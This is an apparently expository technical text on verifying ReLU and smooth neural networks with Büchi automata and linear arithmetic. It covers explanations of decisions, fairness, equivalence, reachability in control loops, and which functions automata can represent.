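In practice, we don't know I in advance and want to find a small set that works. Sälzer and colleagues suggest trying every set of a given size l, which takes up to "m choose l" emptiness checks. For an image with 784 pixels, there are 306,936 sets of two pixels and about 2.3 × 10²² sets of ten. They leave open whether one can avoid trying all of them, but they cite a proof that finding a minimum sufficient reason is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, which makes a general shortcut unlikely. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems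 of the form "is there a choice such that, for all inputs, …?", and it is believed to be harder than NP.

We can still find a reason from which no feature can be removed, using only m checks. If a set is sufficient, every set that contains it is too, since fixing more features leaves fewer inputs to consider. We can therefore start with all features and go through them once, dropping each feature if the remaining set is sufficient. For the image, this takes 784 checks. The result may not be the smallest reason. If feature 1 is sufficient alone and features 2 and 3 are sufficient only together, a search that starts by dropping feature 1 ends with features 2 and 3.

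All these checks can share most of their computation. We intersect the network automaton with the output automaton once and delete the output tracks. The resulting automaton accepts exactly the inputs outside the class of r. For each set I, we then only fix the corresponding tracks to the digits of r and test for emptiness. We can also reuse this automaton for robustness checks around other reference inputs of that class.

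The check needs two copies of the network when neither input is fixed. Bollig gives a fairness property of this kind for a network that decides on loans. Any two applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender or ethnicity, must get the same decision. A violation is a pair of inputs that agree on the non-sensitive features but have different classes. The search for a violation uses the two-copy construction without the condition x′ = r, and it covers all applicants instead of explaining one decision.

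Global robustness also compares two free inputs, and requires any two that are close together to have similar outputs, wherever they lie. *Reluplex* checks this with two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLU nodes, and the search is no longer confined to a small region. *Reluplex* reports proofs of global robustness only for small networks. For automata, two copies with k states each can have up to k² combined states, so the 81 useful states of the product for the absolute-value network could become 6,561.

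## Equivalence, nested quantifiers and networks in a control loop

The checks so far all search for a single violation, such as an input or a pair of inputs. Some properties don't have this form. For example, to show that a network can produce every output vector, we have to find a suitable input for each of infinitely many outputs. Bollig defines a logic that can express such properties and an algorithm that translates its formulas into Büchi automata.

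### A logic for specifying networks

The logic extends linear real arithmetic. Its terms are sums of rational constants and products a·x of a rational constant a and a variable x. Its formulas compare two terms with "≤" and combine these comparisons with "not", "or" and "there exists". We can define "and", "for all", "=" and "<" from these. Bollig adds one kind of atomic formula, N(x₁, …, xₘ) = (y₁, …, yₙ), which is true if the network N outputs (y₁, …, yₙ) on the input (x₁, …, xₘ). A formula can include several networks.

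In the formulas below, R is a region of inputs that we can describe in linear arithmetic, K is the set of non-sensitive features, and top(y) is the set of classes that share the largest output.

| Property | Formula | Quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence of N and M on R | ∀x, y, z: if R(x), N(x) = y and M(x) = z, then top(y) = top(z) | only "for all" |
| Fairness on R | ∀x, x′, y, y′: if R(x), R(x′), N(x) = y, N(x′) = y′ and xᵢ = x′ᵢ for all i in K, then top(y) = top(y′) | only "for all" |
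| Injectivity | ∀x, x′, y: if N(x) = y and N(x′) = y, then x = x′ | only "for all" |
| Surjectivity | ∀y ∃x: N(x) = y | both |

Equivalence is useful when M is a smaller version of N. If they agree on R, we can replace N with M on R. The formula compares classes because a compressed network rarely reproduces the original outputs exactly.

Bollig writes top(y) = top(z) as a disjunction over all sets of classes, which has 1,024 cases for ten classes. A shorter version requires, for each class i, that yᵢ is a largest output of N if and only if zᵢ is a largest output of M. Its length is polynomial in the number of classes.

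The negation of a "for all" formula is a "there exists" formula, so for the first three properties we can search for a violation as before. To refute injectivity, for instance, we look for two different inputs with the same output. Surjectivity is different because a violation is an output y that no input produces, and "no input" is a claim about all inputs.

Some formulas only appear to mix quantifiers. Since N has exactly one output for each input, "there is a y with N(x) = y and φ" is equivalent to "for all y, if N(x) = y then φ". Bollig's formula for permutation invariance, which requires the output to stay the same when we reorder the inputs, has the form ∀x ∃y, but we can rewrite it with "for all" alone. (His formula also lists all m! orders. Two reorderings are enough, a swap of the first two inputs and a shift of all inputs by one place, because repeating these produces every other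 order.)

For the same reason, N(x) ≠ y is equivalent to "there is a z with N(x) = z and z ≠ y", so negating a network atom does not require a complement. Sälzer and colleagues suggest comparing two networks through the symmetric difference of their relations. We can build it from the two network automata and an automaton for z ≠ y, using only union, intersection and projection. The result stays in their eventually-always class, although they expect that the symmetric difference will in general need a Büchi automaton outside it.

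Bollig shows that satisfiability is NP-complete for formulas whose only quantifiers are "there exists", and that verifying the corresponding "for all" statements is coNP-complete. Satisfiability is in NP because we can guess which of the alternatives in the formula hold and which ReLU nodes are active, leaving only a system of linear inequalities to solve.

For hardness, he uses a proof by Sälzer and Lange that turns a propositional formula into a network with one input per variable. If the inputs are 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 1 if at least one of the three variables in a clause is true and 0 otherwise. A negated variable x is replaced by 1 − x. The sum over all clauses is the number satisfied. The network also outputs ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − x) − 1/2 for each input x. This is zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring it to be zero forces every input to be 0 or 1.

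### Translating a formula into an automaton

Bollig first moves all quantifiers to the front and rewrites "for all" as "there is no … such that not". Each variable and each term gets a track, and one automaton checks that the tracks for the terms hold the right values. The translation then follows the structure of the formula:

- A comparison of two terms becomes the automaton for "≤" on their tracks.
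- "Or" becomes a union.
- "Not" becomes a complement, restricted to well-formed words.
- "There exists" becomes the deletion of a track, followed by the closure step for leading zeros.

We can replace each network atom with a formula for its nodes or use the finished network automaton directly.

As an example, we check whether the network N for |x| is surjective. The formula for surjectivity, ∀y ∃x: N(x) = y, is equivalent to "there is no y such that no x satisfies N(x) = y".

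1. We start with the minimal automaton for y = |x|, which has nine states and reads the tracks x and y.
2. We delete x. If y has a plus sign, any digits are possible, because x can have the same digits. If y has a minus sign, only zeros are possible. The automaton is now nondeterministic, since a 0 on y can come from the column (0, 0) or (1, 0). Making it deterministic and minimising it leaves five states, which recognise y ≥ 0.
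3. We take the complement among the well-formed words. It contains the words with a minus sign and at least one 1, which encode y < 0, and it also needs five states.
4. We delete y. No tracks are left, so every column is the same empty tuple and there is only one infinite word. The automaton accepts it, because step 3 left a non-empty set. So there is a y without a suitable x.
5. The last "not" reverses this answer, so the network is not surjective.

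If we run the emptiness check after step 3 instead, it gives us an output that the network cannot produce, such as −1.

For the network y = x/8, every y has a suitable x. Step 3 therefore leaves nothing, provided that step 2 includes the closure step. The closure step is needed because x can have more integer digits than y.

### Why repeated complements are manageable

A formula with several alternations of "for all" and "there exists" requires a complement after each group of deletions, and we have to make the automaton deterministic before each complement. The breakpoint construction does this for weak automata, but we cannot always relabel its result as a weak automaton. When we cannot, we need the more complicated algorithms for general Büchi automata after the next deletion.

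Boigelot and colleagues proved that this never happens for linear arithmetic, even if some variables range over the integers. For real variables alone, the proof uses quantifier elimination, which turns every formula of linear real arithmetic into an equivalent one without quantifiers. For example, "there is a z with x < z and z < y" is equivalent to x < y. So every formula, however deeply its quantifiers are nested, defines a set that a finite combination of linear inequalities can describe, and deterministic weak automata can recognise all such sets.

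With integers, the sets can be more complicated. No finite combination of linear inequalities defines the set of all integers, for example. Boigelot and colleagues therefore split each variable x into an integer part x_I and a fractional part x_F with 0 ≤ x_F < 1. They then rewrite each atomic formula so that the two kinds of parts are separate. The inequality x ≤ y becomes

x_I < y_I, or x_I = y_I and x_F ≤ y_F,

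and the equation x = y + z becomes a case without a carry and a case with one:

x_I = y_I + z_I and x_F = y_F + z_F, or x_I = y_I + z_I + 1 and x_F = y_F + z_F − 1.

Moving the quantifiers inwards turns the formula into a combination of formulas about integers only and formulas about fractions only. If we fix the integer parts of the free variables, each integer formula is either true or false, and the remaining formulas define a set described by a finite combination of linear inequalities between the fractional parts. There are countably many choices for the integer parts, so the whole set is a countable union of such sets, and therefore of closed sets. The same is true of its complement, because the negated formula belongs to the same logic.

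These two properties carry over from sets of vectors to the sets of words that encode them. Earlier results in automata theory show that an omega-regular language has both properties exactly when a deterministic weak automaton recognises it. So after each breakpoint construction, we can relabel the automaton's components to make it weak again. We can then minimise it with Löding's algorithm and swap accepting and non-accepting states to get the complement.

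### How large the automata can become

As with formulas about integers, the minimal automata are much smaller than a step-by-step estimate, which adds an exponential for each alternation of quantifiers. Bollig reports two upper bounds on the size of the minimal deterministic weak automaton for a formula. Felix Klaedtke proved a doubly exponential bound for linear real arithmetic, and Jochen Eisinger proved a triply exponential one for the version that also includes integers. Eisinger's bound is of the same order as Klaedtke's bound for integers alone. Since we can translate network atoms into linear arithmetic in polynomial time, the bounds also apply to formulas about ReLU networks.

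The bounds also limit the intermediate automata if we minimise after every step. Each subformula is itself a formula, so its minimal automaton is at most doubly exponential in size for real variables. Deleting a track and making the result deterministic can add one more exponential, which the next minimisation removes. The computation therefore needs at most triply exponential space for real variables, however many alternations the formula has. For integer arithmetic, Bollig cites an algorithm by Durand-Gasselin and Habermehl that avoids the extra exponential and computes the automata in triply exponential time.

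Bollig concludes from these results that automata-based procedures "may still enjoy a good complexity and run well in practice". The bounds rule out growth that no fixed number of exponentials can bound. But a doubly exponential bound still permits 2^(2^10) = 2^1024 states, more than 10³⁰⁰, for an exponent of only ten bits, so we can infer little from the bound alone about the running time on a real network.

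### Predicates on digits

Because automata read digits, we can add conditions to the logic that are hard or impossible to express with linear inequalities. One of Bollig's exercises is to prove that verification remains decidable when we add the atomic formula "x is a power of two", which is true for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

The translation stays the same except for one additional deterministic automaton, which has eight states and recognises both the usual and the dual encodings of these numbers. The usual encodings have a plus sign, a single 1 before the point, and zeros everywhere else. The dual encodings have a plus sign, any number of leading zeros, and then only 1s, as in 4 = 011.111….

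No formula of linear arithmetic over the reals and integers defines the powers of two, because any set of integers defined by such a formula eventually repeats with a fixed period, while the gaps between powers of two keep growing. If we add a predicate for "x is a power of two", the argument that weak automata suffice still works. The predicate means that x_F = 0 and x_I is a power of two, so it only adds another formula about integers, which is true or false once we fix the integer parts. This argument does not extend the size bounds, which concern formulas without the predicate.

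A formula can express much more if it can set conditions on individual digits. It can then define every set of natural numbers that a finite automaton recognises. *A natural axiomatization of Büchi Arithmetic* (2026) gives a formula over the natural numbers that describes the run of any finite automaton on the digits of its inputs. For each state q, the formula contains a number w_q whose digits are 1 at the steps where the run is in q and 0 elsewhere. The formula requires that exactly one of these numbers has a 1 at each step, that the run starts and ends in the right states, and that each step follows a transition that matches the input digits.

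For neural networks, the most useful digit predicate is probably "x has at most k fractional digits", because it lets us restrict a check to the inputs that a fixed-point device can store. For a fixed k, the predicate holds exactly when 2^k·x is an integer, so it is already expressible in linear arithmetic with integers.

The automaton reads any k columns after the point. Each track must then continue with all 0s or all 1s forever. For m tracks, there are 2^m combinations of endings, and the automaton has 2^m + k + 3 states. If we only want to test an intersection for emptiness, one encoding per vector is enough, and we can allow only endings in 0s. This leaves k + 3 states, regardless of the number of inputs. Limiting the integer part to i digits adds i states.

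This can change the result of a robustness check. In the example with y₁ = x, y₂ = ReLU(4x − 2) and inputs from 1/3 to 2/3, the only violation was x = 2/3, whose binary digits alternate forever. Adding the new automaton to the intersection makes the language empty for every k, so the network is robust on all inputs that a fixed-point device can store, at any precision.

The network in this check still computes exactly, whereas the device also rounds intermediate results. We can describe this rounding in the same logic. For example, y is z rounded down to k fractional digits if y has at most k fractional digits and y ≤ z < y + 2^(−k). We can add such a condition after each node.

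A Büchi automaton can recognise the predicate "x has finitely many fractional digits", with no fixed limit on their number, by guessing when the digits become constant. No deterministic Büchi automaton can do this, for the same reason that none can recognise the words with finitely many 1s. Formulas with this predicate are still decidable, but complementing them can require the general Büchi algorithms.

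### A network that controls a system

A network in a controller doesn't compute just one output. It reads the state of a physical system, outputs a control signal, and reads the new state one step later. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, model this with two functions. The controller is a ReLU network N that maps d state variables to c control values. The plant P, which is the system under control, maps the old state and the control values to the new state:

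u_k = N(x_(k−1)), x_k = P(x_(k−1), u_k).

The reachability problem is to decide whether some initial state in a given set leads to a target state after some number of steps. The target states are usually bad ones, such as collisions, so the system is safe if it can't reach them.

If a Büchi automaton recognises the plant's input-output relation, we can check any fixed number of steps of the control loop. Schilling and Zimmermann change the network automaton so that it copies its input to additional tracks, because the plant needs the old state as well as the control values. Joining this automaton with the plant automaton and deleting the control tracks gives the relation between the old and the new state. Joining k copies of the result gives the relation for k steps.

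The automaton for this relation can grow quickly. Suppose the network computes 2x and the plant uses the control value as its new state. After k steps, the relation is y = 2^k·x, and its automaton needs at least 2^k + 2 states.

We can often avoid this growth by storing only the set of states the system can be in. We intersect the automaton for the current set with the one-step automaton, delete the tracks for the old state, and minimise. If the doubling system starts between 0 and 1, it is between 0 and 2^k after k steps, and the number of states in the automaton for this interval grows only linearly with k.

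Büchi automata can describe plants that switch between finitely many modes, each with its own linear rule for the next state. Schilling and Zimmermann call these multi-mode linear maps. Linear inequalities on the new state and the control values determine the next mode, and must always allow exactly one. Such a model can describe an adaptive cruise control, for example. The automaton computes a linear function and checks the inequalities, and the current mode is one more number in the state.

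### Unbounded runs

Without a limit on the number of steps, the reachability problem is undecidable. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this with two-counter machines, which are programs whose two counters hold natural numbers. Each line of such a program increases a counter, decreases it (unless it is zero), or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it stops.

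In the proof, the plant again uses the control values as the new state, and the network computes one step of the program. The state consists of the line number p and the counters c₀ and c₁. For each line l, a few ReLU nodes check whether it is the current one. With h = ReLU(p − l + 1), the value

a = ReLU(h − 2·ReLU(h − 1))

is 1 if p = l and 0 for every other integer p. To increase c₀ in line l, the network adds a to both c₀ and p. To decrease it, the network replaces c₀ with ReLU(c₀ − a) and adds a to p. For a jump, it can use ReLU(a − c₀), which is 1 only if line l is current and c₀ is zero.

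The parts for all lines work in parallel, and every part except the one for the current line returns the state unchanged. With r parts, the network adds their results and subtracts r − 1 copies of the old state, which leaves the new state. The program stops if and only if the system reaches a state with the number of the final line.

The problem is therefore undecidable even for networks with integer weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and a single initial state. One hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs and outputs can grow with the program. The new network computes all layers of the old one in parallel, and each layer passes its result to the next through the control loop, so seven steps of the new system correspond to one step of the old one. A 1 cycles through seven additional inputs, so the intermediate states can be ignored.

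This proof relies on unbounded counters. If the whole state must fit in a fixed number of bits, there are only finitely many states, and we can follow each run until a state repeats.

Reachability is still semi-decidable if Büchi automata describe the plant, the initial states and the target states. The procedure of Schilling and Zimmermann checks whether the system can reach the target in k = 0, 1, 2, … steps. If it can, the procedure eventually stops with an accepted word that contains a rational initial state from which the system reaches the target. If the system is safe, the procedure runs forever. For a multi-mode linear map with a single rational initial state, simulation with exact fractions would do the same, so the automata are mainly useful for infinite sets of initial states. Finite unions of polyhedra could also represent such sets if the plant preserves this form, but automata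 allow more general sets, such as the natural numbers.

The procedure may never stop, even on a simple safe system. Let N(x) = −ReLU(x)/2, let the plant add the control value to the state, and let the target be x ≤ 0. Starting from x = 1, the state halves at each step and never reaches 0, so every check yields an empty language and the procedure continues.

We can use an invariant to prove that this system is safe. An invariant is a set that contains every initial state and no target state, and that the system never leaves. Here, the set of all x > 0 is an invariant. To check that the system never leaves it, we have to show that x + N(x) > 0 for all x > 0. This formula uses only "for all", so it needs a single emptiness check. We can check all three conditions in this way whenever a Büchi automaton recognises the proposed invariant, and a successful check proves safety for runs of any length.

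But not every safe system has an invariant that a Büchi automaton recognises. If every safe system did, we could try all Büchi automata as invariants while searching in parallel for a reachable target state. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the reachability problem would be decidable, which it is not.

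## Which functions the encoding can and cannot represent

The checks so far assume that an automaton can represent the network. This is always true of ReLU networks with rational weights, but many networks also contain a sigmoid, a softmax or a product of two computed values. We call a function f regular if some Büchi automaton recognises its graph, the set of all pairs (x, f(x)), written in some base. The base is 2 unless stated otherwise.

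### Rational inputs have rational outputs

A regular function takes a rational value at every rational input q. Intersecting the automaton for the graph with one that accepts all pairs whose first number is q gives an automaton that accepts only encodings of (q, f(q)). Every non-empty omega-regular language contains an ultimately periodic word, so f(q) is rational. *Continuous Regular Functions* (Block Gorman, Hieronymi and colleagues, 2019) gives this proof and notes that it also works if x and f(x) use different bases.

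One input is often enough to show that a function is not regular:

- Multiplication by √2 gives √2 at x = 1.
- The sigmoid σ(x) = e^x/(1 + e^x) has the value s = e/(1 + e) at x = 1. If s were rational, e = s/(1 − s) would be too.
- For t = tanh(1), we have e² = (1 + t)/(1 − t), and e² is irrational.
- The logarithmic ReLU, ln(ReLU(x) + 1), gives ln 2 at x = 1.

Restricting the inputs to a small interval doesn't help. For every rational x except 0, e^x is transcendental, so σ(x) and tanh(x) are irrational.

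The test applies to the function, not to individual weights or nodes. For example, ReLU(√2·x)/√2 has two irrational weights but equals ReLU(x), and σ(x) + σ(−x) is always 1.

Squaring passes this test, since the square of a rational number is rational. But an automaton reads inputs and outputs in the same way, so we can fix the output instead. If squaring were regular, the pairs (x, x²) with x² = 2 would form a non-empty omega-regular set without a rational point, which is impossible. The softsign activation, x/(1 + |x|), passes in both directions because it and its inverse, y/(1 − |y|), both map rational numbers to rational numbers, so we need a different argument to exclude it.

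### Differentiable regular functions are affine

Block Gorman and colleagues proved that if x and f(x) are written in the same base, every differentiable regular function from [0, 1] to [0, 1] has the form f(x) = αx + β with rational α and β. Rescaling extends this result to any interval with rational endpoints.

A short proof uses the fact that an automaton has finitely many states. The set of states it can reach after reading a prefix determines which continuations it accepts, so only finitely many different sets of continuations are possible. A prefix with n fractional digits on each track fixes a square with sides of length 1/2ⁿ, and its continuations describe the part of the graph inside this square, enlarged 2ⁿ times. Across all such squares, for every n, only finitely many different enlarged parts can therefore occur.

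Suppose f has the derivative s at some point x. For each n, take a binary interval of length 1/2ⁿ that contains x, and enlarge the graph above it 2ⁿ times. As n grows, the enlarged graph gets arbitrarily close to a straight line of slope s, because f is differentiable at x. For large n, the graph above the interval passes through a bounded number of stacked squares, so apart from vertical shifts there are again only finitely many pictures. At least one of them therefore occurs for infinitely many n. This picture must be exactly a line of slope s, so f is affine on some binary interval that contains x. If x is an endpoint of binary intervals, we apply the argument on both sides.

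If f is differentiable everywhere, it is therefore affine near every point, so its slope cannot change and f is affine on the whole interval. Its coefficients are rational because f(0) and f(1) are.

For squaring, we can see directly why finitely many states are not enough. Let a binary interval start at m/2ⁿ, and let u between 0 and 1 be the position within it. Measured from the left end and enlarged 2ⁿ times, the graph has the height

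2ⁿ · ((m + u)²/4ⁿ − m²/4ⁿ) = (2mu + u²)/2ⁿ.

The coefficient of u² is different for every n, so each further digit leads to pictures that did not occur before.

Block Gorman and colleagues prove a stronger theorem that assumes only that the function is continuous. With equal bases, a continuous regular function is Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. They show that such a function is affine near every point outside a set of total length zero that is not dense in any interval. Their proof treats the graph as a fractal made of shrunken copies of finitely many shapes. For an automaton whose states can all reach each other, they show that the length of the graph equals the distance between its two most distant points, so the graph is a straight segment.

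The theorem excludes every activation function that is differentiable and curved on some interval, including softsign, softplus and GELU, which is common in language models. It also excludes multiplication of two variables, since intersecting an automaton for x·y = z with one for x = y would give an automaton for squaring, which the theorem rules out.

This matters for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because their attention mechanism multiplies "query" and "key" vectors that the network computes from its input, then passes the products through a softmax. Even without the softmax, the products would be a problem. An automaton can handle a product only if one factor is a rational constant or takes finitely many rational values, so that each case is a multiplication by a constant.

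A function that no automaton can represent can still be verified by other means. Bollig recalls Tarski's result that the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order is decidable. Later algorithms decide it in doubly exponential time. The result applies to networks that combine ReLU nodes with products, as long as they contain no exponential function.

### What ReLU networks compute

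A function is continuous piecewise linear if it is continuous and agrees at every input with at least one of finitely many affine functions. Arora and colleagues proved in 2018 that ReLU networks with real weights compute exactly these functions. It is simple to show that every such network computes a continuous piecewise linear function, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains. A single ReLU node has two affine pieces, and linear combinations and compositions of continuous piecewise linear functions are also continuous piecewise linear. If all weights are rational, the pieces have rational coefficients, because combining affine functions only adds and multiplies their coefficients.

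For the other direction, *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives an explicit formula for functions of one input. Let the slopes from left to right be m₁, …, mₙ, let the breakpoints be x₂ < … < xₙ, and let (x₁, y₁) be a point on the first piece. Then

f(x) = y₁ + m₁·(x − x₁) + (m₂ − m₁)·ReLU(x − x₂) + … + (mₙ − mₙ₋₁)·ReLU(x − xₙ).

Each ReLU term changes the slope at its breakpoint and has no effect to the left of it. For example, ReLU(x + 2)/4 − ReLU(x − 2)/4 is 0 up to x = −2, rises with slope 1/4 until x = 2, and stays at 1 from there onwards.

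If the pieces have rational coefficients, all weights in this formula are rational. Because f is continuous, two neighbouring pieces have the same value at the breakpoint between them. The breakpoint therefore solves a linear equation with rational coefficients, so it is also rational.

*A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) writes a continuous piecewise linear function of d inputs as a linear combination of maxima, each of at most d + 1 affine functions. Every such function is also a maximum of minima of its own affine pieces, a standard form that is more convenient for rational coefficients because it introduces no new coefficients. Bollig's maximum network has integer weights, and min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b), so small networks with integer weights can compute all the maxima and minima. ReLU networks with rational weights therefore compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear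 functions whose pieces have rational coefficients.

This result sets no limit on depth. *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks With Bounded Depth* (2025) proves that networks whose weights are all decimal fractions need at least ⌈log₃(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers to compute max(0, x₁, …, xₙ). Every floating-point number is a decimal fraction, so the bound applies to networks with floating-point weights. For n = 100, the bound is five hidden layers, and comparing the numbers in pairs takes seven.

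### Regular functions that no ReLU network computes

Automata can represent many functions that are discontinuous or have infinitely many pieces. In the table, the Cantor set consists of the numbers between 0 and 1 that have a base-3 expansion without the digit 1.

| Function | Why no ReLU network computes it | Bases that work |
|---|---|---|
| Step from 0 to 1 at x = 0 | It jumps | All |
| Rounding down to an integer | It jumps | All |
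| Distance to the nearest integer, for all real x | It has infinitely many pieces | All |
| Distance to the Cantor set | It has infinitely many pieces | 3 and its powers |
| Cantor function | It has infinitely many pieces | For example, 3 for x and 2 for f(x) |

Linear real arithmetic can define the step function, and adding integers makes it possible to define the next two functions. *Computable classifications of continuous, transducer, and regular functions* (2020) notes that a step function with finitely many steps is regular if all its breakpoints and values have finite binary expansions. Other rational breakpoints and values also work, since an automaton can compare a track with any rational constant.

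Block Gorman and colleagues give the distance to the Cantor set as an example. This function is continuous and has one tent-shaped piece over each of the infinitely many gaps in the set. The distance to the set of numbers whose binary digits come in pairs 00 and 11 is a similar function. It is continuous and regular in base 2, but no ReLU network computes it.

The Cantor function rises continuously from 0 to 1 but is constant on every gap of the Cantor set. To compute it, we write x in base 3, drop every digit after the first 1, replace each 2 with a 1, and read the result in binary. A five-state automaton can check this digit by digit. One state handles the digits before the first 1, with columns (0, 0) and (2, 1). The column (1, 1) leads to a second state, which allows any digits for x but only zeros for f(x). The other three states accept the second expansions of numbers that have two.

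Automata can represent functions that are discontinuous at every point, such as the function that is 1 if x has a finite binary expansion and 0 otherwise.

In 2013, Swarat Chaudhuri, Sriram Sankaranarayanan and Moshe Vardi proposed "regular real analysis", the study of regular functions with automata. One of their aims was to decide automatically whether such a function is continuous. Bollig's translation from formulas to automata shows why this is possible if the bases are equal. The usual definition of continuity, "for every x and every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that …", uses only addition, order and values of f. The same is true of monotonicity, and of the Lipschitz condition for a given rational constant λ, since λ·|x − x′| only multiplies by a constant. But because a regular function need not be definable in linear arithmetic, complementing the automata can require the algorithms for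 general Büchi automata.

Chaudhuri and colleagues left open whether one can decide differentiability. For equal bases, Block Gorman and colleagues show that this is in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Because a differentiable regular function is affine, it is enough to check that

f((x + x′)/2) = (f(x) + f(x′))/2 for all x and x′.

They build an automaton of polynomial size that accepts the pairs satisfying this equation and check whether it accepts every pair.

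A similar formula can decide whether some ReLU network computes a given regular function on [0, 1]. The function must be continuous and have finitely many breakpoints. The formula can express finiteness by requiring that the breakpoints have no accumulation point, because every infinite set of points in [0, 1] has one. A breakpoint is a point where the midpoint equation fails in every neighbourhood, so linear conditions on x, x′ and values of f are again enough.

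### The choice of base

The automaton for a ReLU network exists in every base. In base r, the remainder update becomes r·d + c·a − b, with digits from 0 to r − 1. The base does matter for functions and sets that linear arithmetic cannot define.

Changing from base 2 to base 4 does not affect which sets automata can recognise, since each base-4 digit is a pair of binary digits. Bases 2 and 3 have no power in common, and converting between them can require unlimited memory. For such pairs of bases, Boigelot, Brusten and Bruyère proved that if deterministic weak automata recognise a set of real numbers in both, then linear arithmetic over the reals and integers defines the set. Such automata can therefore recognise the powers of two in base 2 but not in base 3. Similarly, the Cantor set requires base 3 or one of its powers.

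For general Büchi automata, the theorem needs the stronger assumption that the bases have different sets of prime factors. Bases 6 and 12, for example, have no power in common but have the same prime factors, 2 and 3, so the same numbers have finite expansions in both. Büchi automata can recognise the set of these numbers in either base, but linear arithmetic cannot define it.

Using different bases for input and output also changes which functions are regular. The Cantor function maps 1/3ⁿ to 1/2ⁿ, so its average slope between 0 and 1/3ⁿ is (3/2)ⁿ. This grows without limit as n increases, so the function is not Lipschitz and cannot be regular with a single base. Chaudhuri and colleagues had claimed that continuous regular functions are Lipschitz for different bases too, but Block Gorman and colleagues point out that the proof covers only equal bases. Their counterexample is the Hilbert curve,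 which fills a square. Each base-4 digit of the position along the curve gives one more binary digit of each coordinate. If both coordinates were Lipschitz functions of the position, the curve could not fill the square.

Using different bases is a serious disadvantage for verification because the digits in a column no longer have the same place value, so we can't use the simple automata for comparing or adding an input and an output.

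### Sigmoid and tanh networks

No one knows whether an algorithm can decide every instance of the verification problem for networks with smooth activations. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, if the networks may use ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh and the logarithmic ReLU, this question is equivalent to one that Tarski posed in the 1950s and that is still open. Tarski asked whether the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function is decidable.

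Translating a network into this theory is straightforward. For a sigmoid node with weighted sum z, for example, Bollig uses the equation y·(1 + e^z) = e^z. The opposite translation has to express the exponential function and multiplication through activation functions. Bollig's version starts with the logarithm. Let η be the logarithmic ReLU. For r between 0 and 1,

- σ⁻¹(r) = ln r − ln(1 − r);
- 2·tanh⁻¹(r) = ln(1 + r) − ln(1 − r);
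- η(r) = ln(1 + r).

Subtracting the second line from the first and adding the third leaves ln r. For r ≥ 1, η(r − 1) alone equals ln r. Exchanging a node's input and output in a formula gives the inverse of its activation function. Exchanging the two variables in the formula for the logarithm likewise gives the exponential function. Multiplication of positive numbers follows from x·y = e^(ln x + ln y), and the other signs are separate cases.

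Bollig's logic allows any combination of quantifiers, but Isac and colleagues prove the equivalence for queries limited to whether a suitable input and output exist. So even searching for a single violation, which is NP-complete for ReLU networks, leads to Tarski's problem. Their construction needs all three smooth functions, so it does not show that networks with only sigmoids are as hard to verify. *Verisig* (2018) proves that reachability is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions on their parameters.

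Exact ties cause the difficulty. Suppose we want to know whether the output of a smooth network can reach 0 on a bounded box of inputs. We can compute its maximum output to any desired precision. If the maximum is above or below 0, we find out after finitely many steps. If it is exactly 0, more precision never settles the question, and we need some other way to prove that the maximum equals 0.

Allowing a small error removes this difficulty. Isac and colleagues recall that reachability is NP-complete for networks with Lipschitz activations, including the sigmoid, if the answer may be wrong by a tolerance ε. They also prove that every property given by a quantifier-free formula of linear arithmetic reduces to reachability. *Verisig* shows that reachability for deep sigmoid networks becomes decidable if we relax all constraints by a rational number δ.

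### Proofs with piecewise linear bounds

We can still use automata to prove properties of smooth networks if we replace each curved activation function σ with bounds. Suppose l and u are piecewise linear functions with rational coefficients and l(z) ≤ σ(z) ≤ u(z) for every z that can occur. The automaton checks l(z) ≤ y ≤ u(z) instead of y = σ(z), so it accepts every correct input-output pair and some incorrect ones. If no accepted pair violates the property, the original network has the property. If an accepted pair does violate it, we have to evaluate the original network on that input, because the violation may come from the bounds.

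For example, we can try to prove that σ(x) ≤ 0.74 for all x between 0 and 1. The tangent at 0 gives the upper bound 0.5 + 0.25x, which allows y = 0.75 at x = 1, so the automaton accepts a violation. This is a false alarm, because σ(1) is about 0.7311. We can add a second upper bound, 0.542 + 0.19x, which is also valid on the whole interval. Its maximum there is 0.732, at x = 1, so the intersection with y > 0.74 is empty and the proof succeeds.

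Products also have linear bounds. If x and y are between 0 and 1, then x·y is at least x + y − 1 and at least 0, and at most the smaller of x and y. Dividing the range of x and y into smaller boxes and bounding the product on each one gives tighter bounds. An irrational weight is simpler to handle because we can bound it between two rational numbers.

On a bounded region, finer bounds bring the accepted outputs as close to the true ones as we like. If a property requires the output to stay below some number and holds with a margin, sufficiently fine bounds therefore prove it. Without a margin, they may never succeed. The network tanh(x) − 2σ(2x) + 1 outputs 0 for every x, because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. If we bound tanh and the sigmoid separately, with finitely many linear pieces, some gap always remains, and the automaton accepts positive outputs. A short calculation proves that the output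 is never positive, but no refinement of these bounds can. (If a network works with a fixed number of bits, it has only finitely many inputs, so a finite automaton can represent it exactly whatever its activation functions are.)

### Networks that read strings

Dhayalkar (2025) claims in *Neural Networks as Universal Finite-State Machines* that feedforward networks are "strictly equivalent in power" to deterministic finite automata. The network imitates an automaton by reading a finite string, with a separate group of inputs for each symbol, and outputting 1 if the automaton accepts the string and 0 otherwise. Sälzer and colleagues instead construct an automaton that describes a network's behaviour on real numbers.

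Dhayalkar's main theorem is correct, but it is weaker than the claim. For every automaton and every length T, it gives a network that works for strings of length T. The network has one transition block per symbol, and each block computes the next state from the current state and symbol. Take the automaton that checks whether a binary string has an even number of 1s, and let s be 0 if the number so far is even and 1 if it is odd. After the next symbol a, the new state is

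ReLU(s + a) − 2·ReLU(s + a − 1).

This is 0 if s and a are equal and 1 if they differ, so we can repeat these two nodes T times.

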